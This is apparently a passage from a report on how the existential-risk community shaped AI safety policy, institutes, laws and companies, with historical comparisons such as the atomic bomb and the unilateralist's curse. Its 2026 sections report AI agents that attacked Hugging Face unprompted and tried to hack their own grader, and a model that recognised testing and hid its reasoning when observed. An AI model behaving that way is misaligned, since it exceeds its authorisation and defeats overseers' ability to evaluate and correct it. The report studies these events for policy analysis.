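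Tests for dangerous abilities are better evidence of impact because companies had less commercial reason to develop such tests. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, a group that Christiano had founded tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire money and computing power. The group, which later became the independent evaluator METR, was also an early source of the idea that a company should decide in advance which abilities would require stronger safeguards. Anthropic adopted such a policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind the following May. Security experts would eventually have tested AI systems for hacking ability anyway, but probably not for the ability to escape human control.

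### Government institutes

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, after a year of public alarm. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

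Even without the community, the British and American governments would probably have set up some kind of expert body after ChatGPT came out. The community's influence is easier to see in what these bodies studied and whom they hired. Ian Hogarth, the investor Britain chose to lead its work, had just written an article calling for AI companies to slow down. Christiano became head of AI safety at the American institute. Without such people, the institutes might have concentrated on bias, privacy or jobs.

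By McAleese's count, the British institute had 75 people in 2025 and the American one had ten. Neither had the power to stop a company from releasing a model. That year, Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A new government can redirect an institute much more easily than it can repeal a law.

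### State laws

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047. The bill was co-sponsored by the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the statement on extinction. It would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut their models down, and they could have been sued if they failed. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Dickens regards this as evidence that a victory was not far off.

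A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill that Wiener had also written. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing whistleblowers. In December 2025 New York's governor signed the RAISE Act after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois lawmakers have taken up their own bill, SB 315.

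Most earlier state bills on AI dealt with matters such as deepfakes and discrimination, and few other lobbyists were asking for rules about catastrophes. The community therefore plausibly brought about these laws rather than joining an existing trend. But the European Union had separately written rules for the most capable models. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, so large companies would have had to meet some similar requirements anyway.

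In *Existential Advocacy*, Bliss studied the movement's lawyers by interviewing 53 people and doing fieldwork inside one of the lawyers' organisations. He found that by 2024 they had helped establish new legal mechanisms on AI safety and the rights of future generations. One interviewee described lawmakers asking how they could think about extinction with so many "crocodiles closer to the boat". The study is good evidence of what these lawyers did, but it doesn't compare the results with what would have happened without them.

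Advocates have also defended existing laws. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. Amodei had publicly opposed the proposal, but so had many governors, state attorneys general and children's charities, and the margin was too wide for the result to have depended on one small group.

### The attack and the letter

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), they also tried to hack the system grading their performance.

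Later that month, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter with 1,171 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the letter as a response to the attack, but the reason the signatories gave was that companies may be close to automating AI research. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, so that the world would have the option, but they did not call for the slowdown itself.

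The fear that machines will design better machines dates back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s. The existential-risk community kept the idea alive when few AI researchers took it seriously, and it helped found companies where many of the letter's signatories work. Both probably strengthened the letter. But the signatories also had their own evidence, since many were watching AI take over parts of their work.

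### Amodei's call to slow down

In September Amodei proposed that companies slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned swarm could do. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

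Amodei's essay allows a rough comparison between the effects of advocacy and events. Advocates asked for a pause in 2023, and no leading company stopped training. Amodei still thinks that request made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to learn from. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Faster progress and the attack can explain why he changed his mind only in 2026, but the advocates' argument can't, because it was much the same in 2023.

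Amodei saw the attack as a small version of a far larger disaster, which is how the existential-risk community had long taught people to interpret such events. A company with no interest in existential risk might have treated it as an ordinary security failure, fixed the fault and moved on. The attack also opened what Kingdon would call a policy window, and Amodei had a proposal ready. He suggested that independent evaluators, such as METR, work inside each company with the same access as employees.

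Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators, and OpenAI followed, which supports the idea of a race to the top. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators have received less access than the companies promised. He thinks the companies mean well but find it costly and inconvenient to protect their trade secrets from people with full access.

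### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that a new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that researchers then found Astra could tell about half the time that they were testing it, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when it knew somebody was reading. OpenAI went ahead with the release even though the testers had warned that they were unable to judge the model's safety.

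The danger OpenAI had discovered was the immediate cause of the pause. The community deserves some credit for the practice of looking for such dangers, but its influence wasn't enough to delay the release until the testers were satisfied. Under its own rules, which it revised in 2025, OpenAI may relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

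Anthropic's delay is a better test because Amodei said it was not caused by a safety incident. The company moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's security and alignment. It also assigned dozens of technical staff to safety work and planned to add more than a hundred others, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A leader with different beliefs would have had little reason to do this just as his company was going public, although a reputation for caution may appeal to investors and customers.

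The delay's effect on the whole industry depends on how far Anthropic is ahead of its rivals. If it is three months ahead, delaying its model by six weeks also delays the most advanced AI by six weeks. If it is two weeks ahead, the same decision delays the most advanced AI by only two weeks, because a rival will have caught up by then. The race still seemed to be going in November, when Zvi's *AI #195* listed new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in a single weekly update.

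### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company promised controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or set a single testing method.

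The companies later agreed to hire an auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported in October that the government had meanwhile formed a "Super Intelligence Force".

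The accord's contents suggest incidents mattered more than advocacy. Companies promised in particular that their models wouldn't hack into other systems, which is what OpenAI's agents had done. Trump also has little sympathy for the community's wider aims, since he has warned that strict rules could slow American progress. But external auditing was already a familiar proposal because safety researchers had been developing it for years. Without the community, the White House would probably still have held an event, but with more emphasis on cybersecurity and less on alignment.

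### The 2026 elections

Candidates who favour stricter oversight did well in the November elections. Public First, a political group funded by Anthropic, Amodei and others, said it had spent more than $63 million. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won, including Wiener, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Leading the Future, which wants lighter regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won.

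These win rates are weak evidence of impact, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without its help. In the groups' most direct clash, Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had written New York's law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Bores lost the primary in June. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both groups then largely stayed out of general-election races.

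Voters had their own reasons to dislike the industry. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, emphasises anger over data centres. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry, and she treats the populists who campaign on such issues as a separate faction from AI safety advocates. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the question did not distinguish fear of extinction from anger about noise or higher electricity bills. In these elections, the safety advocates mostly benefited from an existing trend.

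### Almost none of it is binding

A sceptic can still say that the community has achieved almost no binding policy. No federal law can stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model. The accord is voluntary, and Amodei himself warned that one company breaking its promises would be enough to endanger the public. The executive order Trump signed the same day tells federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" but imposes no duties on companies, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains.

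The state laws are binding but mostly require companies to publish and report information. Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote one risk framework to comply with SB 53 and kept another as its real policy, which suggests that a company can satisfy the law without changing how it operates.

Dickens thinks part of the problem is how the community spends its money. By his rough estimate, work to get safety ideas adopted receives less than a tenth as much funding as research. He also cites an estimate that three people research AI governance for every one who advocates it. If he is right, the weak record may be due more to a lack of effort than of ability.

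The position could change quickly. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a Trump veto, they would need eleven, plus up to forty Republicans in the House. The article suggests that measures such as whistleblower protection and better security for AI models might attract that many.

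On 30 November Amodei also published an outline for federal legislation. It would require risk assessments, testing by the government or licensed outsiders, and evaluators inside companies. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. The government could also block models whose safeguards were too weak for their abilities. Anthropic plans to try a waiting period of only 14 days. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), some experts said the proposal would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI altogether.

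Voluntary promises can also gain some legal force. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out that commitments like the accord may shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. If an AI system caused serious damage, a court might ask why its developer had ignored precautions that six competitors had accepted.

### Did the community speed up AI?

Other critics think the community has had a large influence and that much of it was harmful. Dickens supports advocacy but believes a lot of it has backfired, because it encouraged people to build AI by telling them how important it would be. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky might have done more than anyone else to hasten human-level AI, by helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. The history of both companies partly supports this claim, though Altman had reason to tease one of his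 harshest critics.

The community supplied money as well as ideas. In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, roughly what OpenAI spent that year. Amodei admits that Anthropic's strategy, which works best if Anthropic leads the industry, has a drawback, because "being ahead also accelerates the field". Zvi argues that when Anthropic races, it induces others to race too, and that its safety standards are still far too low to justify this. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be sincere, but doubts that an industry should regulate itself when the man proposing how to do it runs the company that is winning the race.

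Defenders of the community can reply that AI would have advanced at nearly the same speed anyway, because computer chips kept improving and Google, Meta and several Chinese companies had the money and talent to build large models. But if another company would have replaced Anthropic as a developer, another might also have replaced it as a leader in safety. The defence works only if companies are easier to replace as developers of powerful models than as leaders in safety. That is plausible, because companies profit more reliably from making models powerful than from being careful. CERN is a similar case, since another organisation that developed the web might not have given it away.

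If Amodei is right that researchers could learn little from early models, bringing the whole history of AI forward by two years may have lost researchers two of the less useful years. But competition also shortens the much more valuable period when models are powerful enough to study but not yet powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and the community's companies have helped to shorten it. A delay in 2026 could therefore make up for a longer acceleration ten years earlier, but only if rivals also slow down.

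Amodei claims that the overall risk is lower than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist. His best evidence is about recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. Zvi thinks this is usually helpful but suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to fit in. The spread of safety policies in 2023 and 2024 is easier to check. It shows that rivals copied Anthropic, though not that the policies made their models safer.

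### A comparison with biosecurity

Several DNA manufacturers agreed in 2009 to screen their orders for dangerous sequences, and the US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, before the existential-risk community was spending much on the problem. Open Philanthropy later funded groups that developed better screening tools and argued for stricter rules. Zvi reported in *AI #196*, in late November 2026, that the United States had a national policy on screening.

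In DNA screening, the community mostly strengthened work that governments and manufacturers had already begun. It has also put much less money into biosecurity than into AI. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave 86% of its 2025 funding to AI and 7% to biosecurity. The community had less chance to shape biosecurity than AI, but it also did less to create the danger, because supporters of DNA screening have not had to start companies that develop the dangerous technology.

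### How large is the influence?

The community has greatly influenced who builds advanced AI and how people describe its dangers. Anthropic and the early safety tests would probably not exist without it, and OpenAI would at least have had a different purpose. Few other groups were working on the subject before about 2015, so nobody was ready to replace the community. This is the strongest evidence in the report so far that a few hundred people can change a major industry.

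The community has had much less influence on what companies must do. In 2026 it prepared people to recognise warning signs and offered remedies, but incidents, faster progress and public anger did most to make companies and politicians act.

It is also less clear that this influence still belongs to a small group. Amodei now runs one of the most valuable AI companies, and a thousand employees of such companies have power over AI that no ordinary campaign has. The early community was small by any standard, but much of its influence today comes from the few early decisions that put some of its members in charge of large companies.

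### Has the influence reduced the risk?

The direction of the influence is much less certain than its size. Suppose that each year of preparation lowers the chance of a catastrophe from AI by half a percentage point, and that the community's research, tests and laws have lowered it by two points in total. If the community also brought powerful AI forward by two years, it has reduced the risk by one point overall, but if it brought AI forward by five years, it has increased the risk by half a point. Nobody knows these numbers well enough to rule out either result.

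Work such as independent testing, whistleblower protection and incident reporting did little to make AI more capable and has probably reduced the risk slightly. Founding leading AI companies had a much larger effect, so it largely determines whether the community has done good or harm overall. It could turn out well if those companies use their lead to secure a slowdown that their rivals also accept. So far they have delayed some training by weeks, while the competition they helped to create has continued.

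## When does a small group's influence make things worse?

Pace recommended high-variance strategies provided that most failed projects do nothing. A commenter on Ngo's 2018 post doubted this condition, because small groups of passionate people had often changed the world for the worse, generally by accident. The commenter cited the Black Hand, a Serbian secret society without which the First World War might not have happened, or might have taken a different form. Ngo agreed that extreme results can be harmful, citing revolutions as a classic example. He was less sure about technology, since he could think of few inventions that would never have appeared without a particular small group.

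### The Black Hand and the First World War

On 28 June 1914, Gavrilo Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia a month later, and within another week all the great powers of Europe except Italy were fighting.

Historians disagree about the Black Hand's part in the murder. 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914* describes it as a group of officers, including the head of Serbian military intelligence, who wanted a greater Serbia. Princip and two of his accomplices belonged to another organisation, Young Bosnia, but they absorbed Black Hand propaganda in Belgrade and got their weapons and training in Serbia. According to Oxford University Press's *Almost “nothing”* (2022), there is no evidence that anyone in the Black Hand helped them except a few rogue members, and its leaders may have tried to stop the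 plot. Myers concludes in *Contradictory Explanations and Elusive Answers* that historians have still not settled where the plot began.

They also disagree about how likely war was without the assassination. In *Beginning the Great War*, a discussion by Levy, Mulligan and colleagues (2014), the historian John Röhl argues that Europe came very close to a general war in late 1912. Germany had decided to support Austria-Hungary if it fought Russia over Serbia, and drew back only when Britain warned that it would probably not stand aside. The political scientist Jack Levy emphasises German fear of Russia, which planned to enlarge its army by 40% by 1917. German leaders thought that after that they could no longer be confident of winning a two-front war. The historian Thomas Otte replies that war was by no means inevitable, and that Germany had no plan for one.

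If Levy is right, another crisis before 1917 could have started the same war. But Germany might have been less willing to fight after 1917, so a delay of a few years could have prevented the war. The assassins also killed a man who had opposed attacking Serbia. They therefore hastened the war, and without them it might never have happened. But the war also depended on decisions by governments. Austria-Hungary's leaders chose to attack Serbia knowing that Russia might intervene.

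The commenter's broader point holds even if the Black Hand mattered less than its reputation suggests. Assassins killed a French president in 1894, an Italian king in 1900 and an American president in 1901 without starting a war, but the assassination in Sarajevo helped start one that killed more than 15 million people. The harm from assassinations has a heavy tail, so somebody who had studied only the earlier murders would not have expected harm on that scale.

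### Why good intentions don't remove the tail

Princip was not trying to help humanity as a whole, but Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) argue in *Counterproductive Altruism* that altruistic projects also have a heavy tail of harm, with the worst doing many times as much harm as ordinary failures. Effective altruists often claim that the best projects do many times as much good as average ones, citing striking examples, systematic studies, and the inefficiency of charity as a market. Kokotajlo and Oprea reply that all three arguments suggest a heavy tail of harm too. For example, a company that hurts its customers will usually lose them, but a charity's donors seldom experience its results, so a harmful charity can keep going as long as donors like it.

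A group that takes on an important project may crowd out someone more competent by discouraging them from trying. If that person would have succeeded, the harm is as large as the good the group hoped to do. Suppose a project would save a million lives. A group thinks it has a 2% chance of succeeding where nobody else would, which is worth 20,000 lives on average. If it also has a 1% chance of displacing someone who would have succeeded, its expected impact falls to 10,000 lives.

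Another argument is that a project's effect depends on many factors multiplied together, such as how many people it reaches and how much it helps each of them. Multiplying many varying factors tends to produce a few enormous results. These can be harmful only if one of the factors can be negative. For example, a safety law might make dangerous research more careful, or it might drive the same research to a country with no rules, in which case everything that makes the law influential would also make the damage larger.

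Kokotajlo and Oprea conclude that people should judge a type of project by its worst examples as well as its best. Imagine a thousand projects, of which 999 each save ten lives and one kills 20,000 people. Together they cause about 10,000 more deaths than they prevent, yet someone who examined a hundred at random would have a 90% chance of seeing only good ones. This also means that stopping a disastrous project can do as much good as running a highly successful one.

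These arguments show that a heavy tail of harm is possible, but not how heavy it is. The stabilising forces that frustrate useful programmes must also frustrate many harmful ones, and a job-training scheme that goes wrong rarely hurts anyone but its participants. People who work on existential risk have less of this protection, because they look for places where a single decision could have enormous and permanent effects.

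### The unilateralist's curse

Harm can also arise when any one of several people can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. The most optimistic person effectively makes the decision, and that person is the most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

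Suppose an act would be harmful, and each of N people has an independent probability p of mistakenly judging it good. Everyone avoids the mistake with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one person acts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten people each have an independent 10% chance of error, and one error is enough to make the group do the wrong thing, the chance that it does so is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. With twenty people, the chance is 88%. This happens even if nobody is selfish, reckless or biased towards action.

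The worse an act is, the less likely someone is to mistake it for a good one. Bostrom and colleagues suppose that each person's estimate of an act's value equals the true value plus a random error from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single person will judge the act good about 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four people goes ahead is about 50%. If the true value is −3, that chance is only about 1% even with ten people. The curse is therefore most dangerous for acts that are moderately harmful or very hard to judge.

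One historical example is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done this in the first half of the nineteenth century, but hardly anyone did. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported about two dozen rabbits to hunt, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

A small group with a veto can do as much damage as one with a dangerous technology, because the same mathematics applies when any one party can block something. If ten countries must all ratify a good treaty and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it as bad, the treaty will fail 65% of the time.

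### What the remedies cost

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They describe three ways to follow it.

People can share their evidence and discuss it before anyone acts. But this takes time, and they may not know who else could act. Sometimes the information itself is dangerous, as with the altered virus, so sharing it would cause the harm they want to avoid.

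They can also demand stronger evidence before acting. A sensible bidder at an auction does something similar by bidding less than the item seems to be worth, because the winner is usually whoever overestimated it most. In one version of the model, if only one person could act, that person should go ahead whenever they estimate the value to be above zero, which happens half the time. If four people could act, each should go ahead only when their estimate is above 1, which happens about a quarter of the time. They don't need to communicate, but they do need a rough idea of how many others could act and how often they are wrong, and few people can make that calculation in practice.

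Finally, they can leave the decision to a law, an institution or a vote. If our ten people needed a majority of six, the chance of a harmful mistake would fall from 65% to about 1 in 7,000. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause held until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety guidelines.

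Voting has weaknesses too. One country's law doesn't bind others, so the most optimistic country may still go ahead. A vote among the people able to act may also be unrepresentative. Somebody who thinks a line of research is wrong is unlikely to build a laboratory for it, so a vote among laboratories would leave out many of its opponents. Voting also corrects only independent errors, so if all the voters rely on the same false report, they will all make the same mistake.

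Conformity also blocks good ideas that most people reject. If each of ten people has only a 10% chance of recognising that an act is good, there is a 65% chance that somebody will do it when they are free to act alone, but a majority will almost never approve it. Bostrom and colleagues accept that mavericks have often driven progress, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked documents about the Vietnam War that most of his colleagues would have kept secret. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats this concession as a reason to reject the principle. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones. They also suggest that the curse may have offset excessive deference to authority in earlier centuries, and that scientists today are less deferential.

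The abolitionists and the ozone chemists held unpopular views, but they had to persuade Parliament or a government before anything happened. A group can publish a dangerous discovery without anyone else's agreement, so the record of these two groups doesn't settle this argument.

### Leo Szilard and the atomic bomb

Leo Szilard faced this problem after he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. In such a reaction, one neutron causes an atom to release several, which then do the same to other atoms. Szilard saw that it might lead to a bomb and assigned a patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

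In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Szilard, by then in New York, asked physicists in several countries not to publish work on whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a Secret* (1976) describes this effort. Enrico Fermi and other colleagues in New York reluctantly held back some papers, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused, which was enough to defeat the plan. In April 1939 the team published an estimate of how many neutrons each split atom releases, and that month two chemists in Hamburg told the German army that uranium might make an extraordinarily powerful explosive. Szilard had more success in 1940, when he persuaded Fermi's group to withhold measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. The Germans rejected graphite and relied on heavy water, which was very scarce, although the cost of purifying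 graphite may also have influenced them.

Szilard changed strategy in August 1939, when he arranged for Einstein to sign a letter. If he couldn't keep the bomb from Germany, he wanted the United States to have one first. The letter achieved little, but the British findings that persuaded the Americans began with two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who feared a German bomb as much as Szilard did. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, argues that the United States would not have made such an effort to build the bomb without scientists to urge it and carry it out. He thinks they may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. The physicists could have had this much influence even though Szilard's letter achieved little, because he was one of many who were worried, and the group as a whole would have been very hard to replace.

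Germany began nuclear research in 1939 but decided in June 1942 not to attempt a bomb. Its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the country needed the labour and materials for other weapons. Belfield adds that the physicist Werner Heisenberg couldn't guarantee that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. The Americans didn't know that Germany had decided against a bomb. Their main effort was just starting, and in its peak year it consumed 0.4% of national output.

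Belfield thinks the scientists were arguably right to act on what they knew, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) reaches the same conclusion. Suppose a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been ten times as harmful as introducing nuclear weapons early. Building a bomb was then justified if the chance of a German one was above 10%. A physicist in 1939 could easily have put it higher than that. By the end of 1944 the chance was close to zero and the original reason for the project had gone, so the scientists should have kept checking their estimate.

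Joseph Rotblat, who later organised the Pugwash conferences, left the project when he learned this. According to Belfield, he was the only scientist to do so, and officials threatened to deport him if he told colleagues why. Others had access to much of the same information but stayed. By then they had spent years on the work, and the United States was still fighting Japan.

Szilard stayed too, but tried to influence how the government used the bomb. In March 1945 Einstein wrote him another letter of introduction to Roosevelt, but the president died before Szilard could meet him. That July, Szilard and about seventy other scientists signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the detailed terms of surrender and had refused them. They warned that rival powers with such weapons would put every city in continuous danger of sudden destruction. The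 petition never reached Truman, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

Leo Szilard had far more influence over the atomic bomb in 1939, when few people understood the subject, than in 1945, when the government had many experts and a finished weapon. By then he could not stop the project he had helped to start. A small group that relies on being able to change its mind later may find that the work can continue without its consent.

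Belfield speculates that without the wartime project, the world might have had no bomb until after Stalin died in 1953, when international control could have been easier to negotiate. The Soviet Union built its own bomb by 1949 only because its spies had learned so much from the American one. But a delay could also have ended badly, if the world had first seen the effects of nuclear weapons in a war between two countries that both had them. The case fits Ngo's doubts about technology fairly well, since the scientists probably hastened a weapon that somebody would eventually have built, though the timing still mattered a great deal.

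Belfield's other main case is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s American analysts, including Ellsberg, believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range nuclear missiles. A secret 1961 estimate put the Soviet total at four, compared with about forty American missiles. By then the fear had helped speed up the American programme, and secrecy had kept most people from learning that the fear was groundless.

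Two mistaken races are too few to show that people usually wrongly believe their rivals are ahead. A reader objected that Belfield's post said little about the opposite error, such as the American belief that the Soviet Union would need ten years to build a bomb, when it needed four. Belfield replied that he meant the post as a cautionary tale rather than a general rule. He wrote it for people who worry about AI and might one day support a crash programme because they fear a less careful rival. Some critics think the community has already made a version of that mistake by founding AI companies.

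### Who should decide?

Szilard's petition raised the question of who had the right to decide how to use the bomb. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked at research centres devoted to existential risk, ask a similar question about their own field in *Democratising Risk* (2024). They argue that a narrow group's values shape both which risks it counts as existential and what it proposes to do about them.

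They call the field's dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to three beliefs. Transhumanism holds that it would be valuable for people to become, or be replaced by, beings with far greater abilities. Total utilitarianism aims for the largest possible sum of well-being, so it favours creating a vast number of happy lives. Strong longtermism holds that the effects of our choices on the distant future can matter more than their effects today.

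These beliefs affect how existential risk is defined. Bostrom's definition includes permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest possible control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that this would put a billion years of fair, sustainable human life without major new technology in the same category as extinction. They suspect most people would disagree. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be correct, but think it risky to rely on one when nobody knows which moral theory is right.

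Cremer and Kemp also object to the field's concentration of power. Its main centres are at Oxford and Cambridge and around San Francisco, and its members advise governments. An earlier version of their paper (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) traced much of the field's money to a few billionaires. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy alone had granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, not all of them existential. Cremer and Kemp most fear what they call response risk, the chance that an attempt to prevent a catastrophe will do more harm than good. The Manhattan Project is a clear example of how that could happen. They recommend studying extinction separately from the question of what future would be best, drawing on a wider range of people and methods, and using democratic deliberation to judge proposed policies.

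One reply is that most of the community's practical work doesn't depend on techno-utopian values, since nearly everyone wants to avoid a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, if only for selfish reasons. This answers the objection for measures such as screening DNA orders, but not for measures that conflict with something else people care about, such as the worldwide monitoring that Bostrom thinks some future technologies might require.

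Reformers are also rarely representative. Most founders of the abolition committee belonged to a tiny religious minority, and the enslaved people whose lives were at stake had no vote. Future generations have no vote either, so a strictly democratic decision could ignore most of the people it affects. But enslaved people could say what they wanted, and some did so in Britain at the time, whereas nobody can ask future people. A group that claims to act for future people therefore faces little risk of contradiction.

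A third reply is that doing nothing also leaves decisions about existential risk to a few people. If everyone working to reduce the risk stopped tomorrow, a few heads of government would still control the world's nuclear weapons, and a few companies would still decide how to build the most advanced AI. Nobody elected those companies' executives. Cremer and Kemp's objection applies to them at least as strongly, so it can't be a reason to leave them alone.

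A small group's influence is preferable when it gives more people a say. A group that publishes its evidence, proposes a law or asks for independent inspections does this, because other people can refuse. A group that builds a dangerous technology itself, because it trusts itself more than its rivals, becomes one more small group deciding for everyone else.

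## Which existential-risk work should a small group choose?

A group that wants to reduce existential risk has to choose a problem and a way of working on it. Ngo thought a group with an unusual goal could pursue it by ordinary methods, but Pace thought it should look for unusual methods too.

### What one good idea is worth

Ngo based his tentative answer to the puzzle on Tyler Cowen's remarks about three famous investors. Ray Dalio made billions from one point about real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Cowen thought it wasn't obvious that Dalio's team knew any better than anyone else. Peter Lynch bought shares in companies whose products he liked, at a time when consumer companies were doing well. Warren Buffett's form of value investing worked for a long time but had brought him no recent big success.

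Ngo concluded that people with a winning idea can achieve great things by exploiting it, but that their success is weak evidence that they could do exceptional things in general. Being a science fiction fan may help someone notice that existential risk matters, but it is little use in founding a company. A philosopher may see that the world's poor deserve help but not know how to end poverty.

This would help reconcile Ngo's views. He thought entrepreneurs had already tried most routes to large-scale influence, but hardly any of them were trying to prevent human extinction. The existential-risk community could therefore have had unusual influence because it started early on an important problem that few others had noticed, even if it was not unusually good at changing the world.

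The analogy with investing is a limited guide to choosing work, because investors find out whether they were right when prices move, while a group that works on existential risk may never find out. The community's early advantage may also not last, just as an investment idea stops paying once enough people have copied it.

### Unusual goals and unusual methods

Ngo distinguished high-impact goals from high-variance strategies. A startup with a strange business idea will probably still do best by joining an established startup training programme, raising money from investors and following the standard advice. Similarly, he thought the community should look for work that suits its members' existing skills and becomes easy once somebody accepts that existential risk matters. He preferred this to grand aims such as improving how people think together.

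He also wanted a broad community with a standard route into the field. Some people would do well in a doctoral programme on AI safety but couldn't teach themselves research the way Nate Soares of Yudkowsky's institute did. Pace favoured a narrower and more committed community. He thought talented people could often find an opening that others had missed, but were less likely to do so in conventional careers.

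Pace's advice leaves open which long shot to choose. In *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (Wiblin, 2017), Beckstead, a philosopher who was then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, explained why his team had decided against funding meat grown from animal cells. The team had spent a couple of hundred hours on the question, and scientists with no stake in the field were very sceptical that costs could fall far enough. Some people argued that the possible benefit justified the gamble anyway. Beckstead replied that a funder who wants long shots should look for the best ones, and that a large possible benefit isn't enough to make a project one of them. Open Philanthropy invested in a company that makes meat substitutes from plants.

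The earlier cases partly support both men. Vaccinating only the people around each smallpox case was unusual, and it worked much better than the standard method. But William Foege's team could try it on a single outbreak before anyone relied on it across a continent. Founding AI companies was the existential-risk community's boldest strategy and had its largest effect, but nobody could test it on a small scale, and it may have increased the risk. An unusual method is therefore a much better choice when a group can find out from a small trial whether it works.

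### How far away is safety?

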